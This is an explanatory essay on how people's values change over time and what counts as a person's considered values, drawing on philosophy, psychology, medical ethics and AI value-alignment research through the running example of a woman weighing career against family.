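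Active methods may also increase the effect of choosing on preferences. One of the two methods always picks the comparison nearest to the point where the person would switch from one option to the other, and choosing seems to change people most in these close calls. The simulated people could not be influenced in this way, so the experiment does not show how large the problem would be with real people.

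### Can people predict what they will come to value?

An observer could ask Mara in her first year what she expects to want later. Her prediction would probably be too close to what she wanted at the time. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this projection bias in 2003. In their model, people understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far:

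predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the person assumes that she will always feel as she does now.

Much of the evidence concerns hunger. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later, at a time of day when they could expect to be either hungry or full. This is how many chose an unhealthy snack:

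| | Would be hungry when it arrived | Would be full when it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected their choices, even though it would be gone in a week. Among those who would be hungry later, being full when choosing lowered the share from 78% to 56%, about 40% of the way to the 26% among those who were full both times. The same calculation for those who would be full later gives about 30%. If these shares are a fair stand-in for value, α was about 0.3 to 0.4.

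With α at 0.4, Mara would predict a future Δ of 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.28 (taking β as 1 again), and expect to spend 57% of weekends at home instead of 80%. The snack study doesn't show whether α is similar for values. People still make this mistake about hunger after being hungry and full thousands of times. Most have never replaced one set of priorities with another, so they might well be worse at predicting the effects of a change in values.

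### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some predictions are impossible as well as biased. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. Before the child is born, a woman can't know what it will be like to be that child's parent, so she can't choose by imagining how life would feel with and without the child and picking the better one. Even if she could, becoming a parent might change the preferences she used to compare them.

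Paul compares the decision to becoming a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but they also say no human could understand why. You can't tell whether it would suit the person you are now, because you would be judging it afterwards as a vampire. She suggests that people can still choose such experiences rationally if they do so to discover what they will become.

Paul's argument concerns what a person can know from her own point of view, so someone else might still be able to predict how she will change. An observer with enough knowledge of Mara's brain, or of people like her, might have known before her first child was born how much she would come to care about being at home. But if Paul is right, asking Mara herself at that time would not have been a good way to find out.

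Several philosophers have replied that a person can draw on other people's experience. Richard Pettigrew argues that someone who doesn't know how much she will value an outcome can treat its value like any other uncertainty. If four in five people similar to her rate an experience at +10 and the rest at −20, its expected value for her is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which she can calculate without imagining the experience.

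For small things, other people's reports are a surprisingly good guide to what we will enjoy. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, and others saw only how much one other woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's errors were about half as large, but most of the women believed the profile and photograph would be more useful. People seem to underrate other people's reports, perhaps because they think of themselves as more unusual than they are.

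The evidence about parenthood is harder to use. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 7% of American parents aged 45 or over said they would have no children if they could start again. Konrad Piotrowski's surveys of younger Polish parents, published in 2021, found that between 11% and 14% regretted having children. From these figures alone, a woman could reasonably expect to be glad she had a child, but most of these parents had chosen to have children, so their answers are a poor guide for someone who is reluctant. The figures also don't show whether she would be among the 7%. Nearly all the parents also judged by the values they had after becoming parents, so they resemble Paul's vampires. Their answers are good evidence of what she would say afterwards, but much weaker evidence of what she would stand by now if she knew everything they know.

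Other people's experience is therefore most useful for predicting the direction of a common change. The average German in the long-running survey cared more about family and less about career at 45 than at 21, and an observer who knew this could have guessed which way Mara's priorities would shift. To guess how far they would shift, or in which year, the observer would need evidence about Mara herself.

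### Trying to acquire a value

Agnes Callard objects that Paul makes these changes seem too sudden. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work for years towards values they don't yet fully have. One of her examples is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't be acting on a love of the music, because she doesn't love it yet, but she would be disappointed if all she got was the grade. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, while hoping that one day she won't need it. Callard says such people have "proleptic" reasons, which combine a motive they already have with a value they only partly grasp.

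Any method that infers values from choices or feelings is likely to give wrong results for an aspiring person. An observer might conclude from the student's behaviour that she values chocolate, or from her own account that she already values the music. She would probably reject both descriptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model doesn't describe her well either, because their learner has fixed tastes and only has to discover them, while the student is trying to acquire a taste.

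Suppose Mara was bored on most of her ten weekends at home in her first year but kept trying, because she wanted to become someone who enjoyed slow days with her children. On the account that people use feelings of reward to revise their beliefs about their values, her boredom is evidence that she doesn't value those days much. If she is aspiring, she sees the boredom as her own shortcoming, which practice might cure. Her response to it could help an observer tell these possibilities apart. Someone who is finding out that she doesn't care for family weekends will tend to stop having them, while someone who is trying to learn to care will look for better ways to spend them, ask other parents what they enjoy, and feel that she has failed when she goes back to the office.

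Aspirations can also fail, and people can take them up under pressure. Mara might be trying to enjoy weekends at home only because her relatives think a good mother should, and she might give up after a year. While she is still trying, an observer can infer that she wants to have the value, but whether she will ever have it depends partly on what happens to her next.

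## Is there a fact about what a person would value after reflection?

Mara may still be working out what kind of parent she wants to be, but there could already be a fact about what she would conclude if she knew more and had time to think carefully. Her present dispositions might determine the answer even if she never does that thinking, just as a glass is brittle even if nobody ever drops it. Her considered values would then be facts about her as she is today, and an observer who knew her well enough could work them out before she did.

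Philosophers call the step from the actual person to a better-placed version of them an idealisation. They disagree about what it should improve and whether everyone who went through it would end up agreeing with each other.

### Four accounts of better conditions

Loeb (1995) reports the American philosopher Peter Railton's view that what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to pursue if they had full and vivid information about themselves and their situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed self acts as an adviser, recommending things for the person who lacks the information rather than for himself. A fully informed Mara would have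 no use for a parenting class, but she might want the actual Mara to take one.

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, counts something as a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, valuing a thing means wanting to want it, and the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance. So Mara would have to imagine a life of free weekends vividly, but she wouldn't have to know every fact about the world. On this account, the man who is averse to divorce but wishes he weren't does not value staying married. Lewis left open who "we" are. If people's dispositions differ enough, someone who calls a thing valuable may be speaking only for himself.

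Michael Smith proposed a stronger view in his part of a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He compared caring about justice with loving the city you grew up in. It would be absurd for people who love Leningrad because they grew up there to disapprove of people who grew up in Berlin and love Berlin, or the reverse. Smith thought that if upbringing alone explained why some people care about justice, it would be just as absurd to disapprove of those who don't. He proposed that an act is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason, which would give every rational creature the same desire. One possible principle is that being able to relieve someone's pain counts in favour of doing so.

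If Smith were right, an observer could learn part of what Mara would value on reflection without studying Mara. But Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had justified neither his claim that reasons for action require this convergence nor his confidence that it would happen. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, now thinks that his 1994 book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticise a person's basic desires, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Even if rational people converged on justice, Mara's choice between family and career seems more like the choice between Leningrad and Berlin.

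In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applies the idea to machines, asking what a very powerful AI should do for humanity. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and he calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. He proposes that the AI work out humanity's volition by asking what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would also have to estimate how people would influence one another as they matured together, and act only where their wishes agreed.

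If a person were more the person they wished to be, they might reject even a strong desire. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The machine can see that Fred actually hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

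| Account | What improves | Whose responses count | If the improved people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | Information and reasoning | The person's own | Different things are good for different people |
| Lewis | Imaginative acquaintance | "Ours", which may mean only the speaker's | People speak only for those who share their dispositions |
| Smith | Reasoning by valid principles | Every rational creature's | Judgements about what is right are all false |
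| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, thinking, character and company | Humanity's | The machine leaves the options open |

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that Yudkowsky considered his proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because he had conflated a way of starting an AI with a description of a good place to live. Its account of how one person's wishes can be hard to extrapolate is still useful for thinking about Mara.

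### Why go by an improved self?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on desires should want to improve them. People charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, nobody would have a reason to charge it. Likewise, if Mara's desires make things valuable for her, it isn't obvious why her current desires aren't enough.

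Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that a desire is for something, and information shows a person what that thing is really like. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between flavours to taste each one accurately. She can do this without assuming that one flavour is best regardless of what she thinks of it. Similarly, we can't learn much from Mara's wish for a year of free weekends until she knows what one would be like.

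This is a good reason to give her more information, but a weaker reason to make her calmer, kinder or more consistent, as several theories also do. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk, wondered whether these theories owe too much of their appeal to being confused with the simpler task of correcting mistakes, like Fred's, about how to get what one wants. Mara wants two things and has to give one up. She can learn from the facts what she would lose by pursuing each, but if people can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, then she won't know which to give up even if she knows all the facts.

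### Can one adviser understand every life?

Railton's adviser has to know what each of Mara's possible lives would be like, including those that would turn her into a very different person. Rosati (1995) doubted that any adviser could. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate the sympathetic life fully, a person needs sensibilities that the obtuse life would destroy. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is different, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

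David Sobel made a similar argument in 1994, which the online summary and discussion *Against utilitarianism* sets out. Suppose the adviser learns about the lives by living them one after another. If she remembers them all, her memories will change what the later ones are like for her. For example, she can't find out what it is like to have known only one village if she remembers forty other lives. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, but then she may judge the lives differently from inside each one, and the theory needs some way to weigh those judgements. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that the limitations these theories remove help shape people's capacity to value things. Mara may treasure a free Saturday partly because she will have only so many of them while her children are young.

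These arguments weaken the case for an adviser who knows everything, but a theory can still use an adviser who knows less. Norlin points out that Rosati argues against theories that require complete information, and that she might accept one based on what a person is capable of knowing. Another reply, from the online discussion, is that an adviser may be allowed some mistakes, since any method of judging lives will make them. A further suggestion there is that when some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, the two lives may simply be incomparable. Mara needs to compare only two ways of spending her weekends, and she has tried both.

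Rosati's other objection is harder to avoid by lowering the standard. She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, but the person may not care what her adviser wants. Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and an empathetic adviser would want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, the advice may not move her. This matters because considered values are supposed to be what the person herself would stand by. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's account can't easily achieve everything he wanted from it.

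### Choosing the idealisation

Carlsmith's main objection is that different ways of idealising a person would produce different values, and nothing independent of the person shows which one to use. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If careful reflection includes reading the novel, she will become an egoist and think she has seen something she used to miss. Before reading it, she would call that brainwashing. She can't settle the disagreement by asking whether her earlier or later self has her true values, because the idealisation was supposed to determine what those are.

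A theorist could try to choose how to idealise a person's values without consulting her, by imagining what everybody would value with full information. Carlsmith thinks a being that could hold all that information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose this being, descended from Carlsmith himself, wants to fill the world with intricate flowing machines and can't explain why in any terms he understands. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, and it isn't clear that this would be a mistake. Full information also doesn't settle how much weight to give to firm intuitions and how much to simple, general principles.

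The right way to reflect could instead depend on the person's current views about reflection. Mara might trust conclusions she reaches alone after a night's sleep more than those she reaches in an argument with her sister. But she may also be torn about how to decide. And if her present view of good reflection couldn't be wrong, she would have to accept any conclusion it led to, even that she should stop caring about her children. Most people who reached that conclusion would start to doubt the procedure.

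Using a person's improved attitudes to choose the procedure for improving them is circular, because they would have to be improved before the choice is made. Requiring that she approve of the procedure afterward doesn't help, because successful brainwashing would also pass that test.

### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose two arguments can change Mara's mind. One is that her children will be young only once, and the other is that her work helps far more people than she could help at home. Her view is measured on a scale from 0 (career first) to 100 (family first), and she starts at 50. In the simplest model, each argument moves her half of the remaining distance towards its end of the scale. In another, she resists once she has taken a side, so an argument against the side she is on moves her only a fifth of the remaining distance.

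| How she responds | Hears the family argument first | Hears the work argument first | After hearing both many more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each argument moves her halfway | 75, then 37.5 | 25, then 62.5 | Swings between about 33 and 67, whichever she heard first |
| She resists arguments against her side | 75, then 60 | 25, then 40 | Stays between about 67 and 83 if she heard the family argument first, or between 17 and 33 if she heard the work argument first |

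In both models, the side of the scale the woman ends on depends on the order in which she hears the same two arguments. More reflection doesn't remove this effect. If every argument moves her halfway, she keeps changing her mind, and her view at any moment depends on what she heard last. If she resists, her view becomes steady, but on the side of whichever argument she heard first.

An observer with a complete record of Mara's brain could predict her view after either order. So there may be a fact about what she would value after each way of reflecting, but no fact about which of these results gives her considered values. Calling one order right requires a normative assumption, much as labelling the parts of her brain did.

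The problem remains even if we imagine an ideal thinker who considers all the arguments at once and gives each its proper weight, because Mara is trying to find out what the proper weights are.

### What reflection does to real people

The order in which people are asked moral questions affects their answers, and training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported an experiment with more than 300 philosophers and much larger groups of other people. They varied the order of moral cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley onto one person to save five, and pushing a man in front of it to save five. Order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, and they might later use those principles to reason about new cases.

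In 2015 the same two researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the order effects, even among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable view of it.

Thinking about one case can reasonably change a person's view of another, but if that were all that was happening, people who had considered both should end up with similar views whichever came first. The experiments are still weak evidence about considered values, because participants reflected for only a few minutes while answering a questionnaire and didn't have to live with the result.

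Deliberative polls give people more time. In this method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, talks in small moderated groups and questions experts, usually over a weekend. Participants answer the same questions before and after:

| Event | Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994 | Sending more offenders to prison is an effective way to reduce crime | 57% | 38% |
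| United States, 2019, Republicans | Undocumented immigrants should have to leave before applying to live in the country | 79% | 40% |
| United States, 2019, Democrats | The federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour | about 83% | 59% |

More than 500 registered voters attended the American event, and a control group answered the same questions without attending, so ordinary inconsistency can't explain the results. The changes were much larger than most surveys find over several years. But a weekend of hearing experts answer questions may mainly change people's beliefs about what a policy would do. Somebody who learns that prison reduces crime less than she thought can change her view of sentencing while caring about crime as much as before. Deliberation would then help people see how to get what they already want, as Railton's adviser does for Lonnie.

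The results also depend on who people talk with. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two places in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one of the two places. After talking, people in Boulder became more liberal and people in Colorado Springs more conservative, even when they gave their opinions privately. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another. The study shows that "what Mara would think after talking it over" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whom she talks with and under what rules. It doesn't show that Fishkin's results are an illusion, because its discussions were short and had no briefing material or experts.

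### Replies to the problem of many answers

Defenders of idealisation can accept all this and reply that the different routes of reflection will lead to mostly the same values. Carlsmith concedes that hardly any version of him, however he reflected, would end up wanting to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so he would be making a mistake if he devoted his life to either. Some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. Similarly, Mara may have definite considered values, with unclear cases only at the edges.

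Suppose an observer tests this by simulating 100 careful reflections by one person, Mara, varying the order of the arguments, the people she talks to and her mood on the first day. Suppose also that she puts her daughter's health above a promotion in 98 of them, and free weekends above her career in 55. The observer could reasonably call her concern for her daughter's health a considered value. Her ranking of weekends and career would still be open, and the observer would be wrong to report that she "really" prefers weekends because 55 is more than 45. The results also depend on which variations the observer includes, and adding a hundred more conversations with her most ambitious colleague would change the numbers.

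Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". He uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. All three should make a helper more cautious about pushing someone towards a goal than about preventing a loss. For example, there might be an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop people destroying it all. Mara's odds are 55 to 45, so a cautious helper would try to keep both her job and her Saturdays available.

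But the indeterminacy may affect more than marginal cases. People ask for help with close decisions between things they care about, and seldom with obvious preferences. In close decisions the arguments are balanced, and a change in their order is most likely to matter. A few undecided cases are a smaller problem for a theory of baldness than an undecided career is for Mara.

Another reply is to let the person choose the procedure as she goes, approving each step before she takes it. Mara might agree to take a month off and talk to parents who made each choice, then decide whether she trusts what she has learned and what to try next. This is safer than handing the whole question to an adviser she can't understand, and it fits Yudkowsky's advice that someone helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to after hearing the reasoning. But a long series of small steps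 can still end somewhere she would have rejected at the start, and each step can change how she judges the next.

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless she gives it that authority. He describes a friend who worried that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. On this view, an observer can tell Mara where different kinds of reflection would lead, but she partly creates her values when she decides which kinds to trust. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. Even on his view, an observer could know Mara's decision in advance if she would trust the same advice in nearly any circumstances, whether she regards the decision as a discovery or a creation.

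### Building considered values by a procedure

Some researchers have stopped looking for a single ideal endpoint and have designed procedures that build a usable set of values from what people think now. Railton has come to a similar view of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, he says that designers can't simply give machines our value system, because people don't have a unique one. He suggests trying to build machines that can learn the most justified value system.

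Stuart Armstrong's synthesis begins with the partial preferences described earlier, the simple comparisons people make while picturing a particular situation. Because nobody has compared everything, he would add answers to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions about situations the person hasn't considered, such as "Would you still want the overtime if an insurer paid for the treatment?" Asking what Mara would want after ten years in a monastery wouldn't count, because those years would do too much to shape her answer. Armstrong aims to avoid disasters and keep most of what the person cares about, and doesn't expect a perfect result.

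The method has to turn conflicting comparisons into one ranking, and the result can depend on the rule it uses. Suppose Mara makes three comparisons that favour home, each with a strength of 2, and two that favour work, with strengths of 4 and 3. Counting comparisons puts home ahead by three to two, but adding strengths puts work ahead by 7 to 6. If the 4 comes from fear of her manager, and she has a higher-level preference not to be ruled by fear, the method might cut the 4 to 1, which puts home ahead by 6 to 4. Armstrong acknowledges that the designer must make such decisions. Writing them down lets Mara, or anyone else, see them and object.

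In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a "moral graph", which draws on many people's judgements about what counts as growing wiser. A language model interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It then writes up the answer as a short description of a value. Participants also read stories about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. Each yes adds weight to an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values that receive the most support through these arrows count as the wisest for that kind of situation.

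The three researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked first. On abortion, values from women who had faced the decision often ranked highly, though nobody had set up the system to treat them as experts.

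The moral graph offers a partial answer to path dependence, because it records the direction of a change as well as where people end up. If nearly everyone thinks that moving from ambition to family makes a person wiser, and hardly anyone thinks the same of the opposite move, that is a reason to prefer one of Mara's two endpoints. But people tend to see someone's true self in whichever changes they approve of, and their judgements of wisdom may have the same bias. A feeling that the process was fair doesn't rule this out. The graph also describes what a population considers wiser, and Mara might reject that view after reflection.

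Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argued in 2024 that designers should not make preferences the target at all. They think preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. A ranking can show that Mara prefers being at home to being at the office, but not that she thinks of being there as a matter of loyalty, or that loyalty might require something different next year. People may also lack a complete ranking, because some goods are incommensurable. The four researchers propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant or tutor, and that everyone the system affects should help negotiate those standards.

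*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Klingefjord, Lowe, Zhi-Xuan and others, calls for "thick" models of value, which would have enough structure to distinguish a lasting value from a passing preference and to apply a value to new situations. The paper presents this as a research programme. Most of the alignment papers that Ahmed and colleagues reviewed take the simpler approach of treating preferences as values.

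An advantage of role-based standards is that people can agree on them even when reflection has no single outcome. Mara, her family and her employer might all agree that a scheduling assistant should never book weekend work without asking her, and that it should remind her on Friday of what she planned on Monday. None of them, including Mara, would need to know whether she would put work or family first after a year of thought. But the rule about weekend work only requires the assistant to ask, so Mara would still have to decide whether to work.

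## When earlier and later values conflict, which should count?

Suppose that when Mara is 35, her firm offers her a partnership that would require weekend work for twenty years. After careful thought, and with good information, she puts her career first. Suppose also that her scheduling assistant can predict with certainty that at 50, after equally careful thought, she will put her family first. Her values at both ages are then known, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant should encourage her to accept. Asking what she would conclude on reflection doesn't settle it either, because she reflects carefully at both ages and reaches different conclusions.

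### Desires that a person has lost

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) writes that between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. By the time he wrote the book, he had lost the desire, although he still thought poetry just as worthwhile. He asks whether his old desire gave him a reason to write poems.

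Few people would say that Mara's old ambition to be a poet should still count when she is 50. But Parfit argued that denying this causes trouble for a common theory of prudence, on which a rational person gives equal weight to all her desires, whenever in her life she has them. On that theory, seventeen years of wanting to be a poet should count for a great deal. If the desire counts for nothing because it is over, then timing does matter, and the theory's defenders need a new reason to give future desires full weight, since a person doesn't have those now either. An assistant that will ignore Mara's old ambition when she is 50 therefore can't easily justify holding her back at 35 for the sake of wishes she doesn't yet have.

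One reply is that people can ignore desires they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. This doesn't help with the poet, who never changed his mind about poetry. The same reply applies to future values. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel of a young man who values risk, spontaneity and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he had to give those later values equal weight, he would have to think twice before signing a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thought the young man should act on the values he accepts now, because it would be indefensible to treat what he now considers worthless as equal to what he considers justified.

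Parfit thinks that expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because anyone who foresees a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement has in effect already changed her mind. So Mara at 35 should turn the partnership down if she believes her later self will be right about family, but she can accept it if she thinks middle age will merely make her tired.

This advice helps the person choosing more than it helps anyone acting for her, who may have to deal with both the woman of 35 and the woman of 50. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates expects to lose his ideals. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it, but she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the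 middle-aged man can't release her from it. Mara's assistant would be in the wife's position if Mara told it at 35 to ignore any later request to cut her hours.

### Giving every self a say

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Richard Pettigrew looks for a rule that takes account of all of a person's values over time. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change how much he valued time with a child compared with time with friends. Pettigrew thinks someone in this position should treat himself as a collective of different selves (*Choosing for Changing Selves I*). Each self scores every possible outcome, and the person takes a weighted average of the scores for each one. He then combines these averages with his current beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and picks the option that comes out highest.

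Here is how that might work for Parfit's poet at 35, with invented scores, and assuming that his values won't change again:

| | Weight | Score for poetry | Score for philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past self | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Present self | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Future self | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Philosophy scores higher with these weights, and would until the past self had more than a third of the total. We could try to be fair by weighting each self by how long it lasts, but the result would then depend on which years we include, and the scores don't determine that. The poet wanted to write poetry for 17 of the 28 years since he was seven, which gives his past self 61% of the weight and puts poetry ahead. If he also counts the 45 more years he expects to live, that share falls to 23% and philosophy is ahead again.

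The choice can also affect what a person's future self will value. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, so conservation, which allows some self-direction, suits her better now than police work, which allows very little. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation does today. Suppose conservation scores 7 both now and later, while police work scores 3 now and 7.2 later. If only her later satisfaction counted, police work would be better by 0.2. If her present and future selves had equal weight, police work would average only 5.1, and her future self would need more than 95% of the weight for police work to score higher than conservation.

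All this assumes that a rating of 7 means as much from one self as from another. A passionate teenager who gives a 10 may care no more than a restrained adult who gives a 7, and nobody can hold both sets of values at once to compare them.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave a different reason for distrusting such sums. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he described how people often stop wanting what they can't have without noticing that this is why, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If a helper counts such a person as satisfied, it can satisfy her by taking her options away. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want less and from learning through experience that something isn't worth having. He suggested that adapted preferences, unlike those learned from experience, tend to reverse when the options return. If Mara at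 50 says she no longer cares about promotion, and her firm has just passed her over for one, her assistant could learn more by finding her a real opening elsewhere than by asking her again.

### Deciding for patients who can no longer decide

Doctors and families already have to choose between a person's earlier and later values. In an advance directive, a person states which treatments she would want or refuse if she became unable to decide. Dementia makes these directives hard to apply, because the patient may be content with a life she once wanted to avoid.

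The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using a real patient called Margo. She had Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student who visited her had described her as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed mystery novels, though she seemed to skip around in them at random, and she painted the same picture day after day. Dworkin supposes that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease, and asks whether doctors should treat her if she now caught pneumonia.

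Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He separated people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical" interests, which concern what makes their lives good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view still stands. Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer and bioethicist, replied in 1995 that healthy people know little about what dementia will be like and may be wrong to think it unbearable. Margo can't revise her wishes as her illness develops, as competent patients can. Many people also don't care much whether their lives form a coherent whole. Dresser concluded that doctors should look after the patient's current interests.

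They disagree about whether a value still belongs to someone who can no longer understand it. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, such as being useful to others, long after they have lost the ability to plan. If she is right, Dworkin's argument applies only late in the disease. Before that, a patient has current values as well as current pleasures, and others can help her act on those values.

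Dutch courts have ruled on a harder version of this conflict. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's who had asked for euthanasia in an advance directive. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. The directive was ambiguous because it referred to her choosing the moment herself. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that doctors may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express a wish.

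There is more reason to follow an advance directive if people's wishes about treatment last. In a 2014 review, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that more than 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time. Refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. But in a 2008 study of older adults, Stefanie Sharman and colleagues found that those who had changed their minds often remembered having held the new view all along. People who don't notice that their wishes have changed see no reason to update a directive that no longer matches what they want.

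Dresser's point about healthy people also has some support. Patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, rate life with one more highly than members of the public do. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues found that former patients, whose colostomies had been surgically reversed, rated it much lower than current patients did. Elster would expect this difference if current patients had adapted their preferences to their condition. But former patients may instead misremember how they felt, in which case current patients' ratings are more reliable. A helper deciding whose ratings to use would need to know which explanation is right, but couldn't tell from the ratings alone because they fit both.

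When there is no directive, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other chosen representatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. Peter Ditto and colleagues found in 2001 that showing such people the patient's directive, or having them discuss it with the patient, did not make their predictions more accurate. Assuming that a patient wants what most people want is about as accurate as asking relatives.

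In 2007, Shalowitz and two colleagues proposed using a statistical model to predict patients' wishes from the preferences of similar people. Brian Earp and colleagues went further in 2024, suggesting that a language model could learn from a patient's own emails, posts and past medical decisions. Researchers have built similar models, called digital twins, from interviews and surveys. These predict a person's survey answers better than simply guessing the most common answer, but their predictions tend to stay too close to the average. That is a serious fault in a model of patients' wishes, because patients with unusual wishes are the ones doctors would misjudge without it.

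Greater accuracy would not settle the argument between Dworkin and Dresser. A model trained on thirty years of Mara's emails would learn from those she wrote as an ambitious lawyer and those she wrote as a devoted mother, and its designers would have to decide how much weight to give the recent ones. Patients may also care about more than accuracy. Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported in 2000 that over 70% of the seriously ill and elderly patients they asked would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preferences followed.

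### A machine that can change the person

Margo's relatives can do little to change her values, but a system that talks to someone every day might change that person's values a great deal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a decision model of this situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine takes actions that change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores them. In this model, the machine's actions can also change the state of the person, which includes her beliefs, moods and preferences. Each state of the person has its own reward function, which can score any event, including events that happen while she is in another state. The machine is given all these functions and the effects of its actions on them, so the difficulties that follow don't come from missing information.

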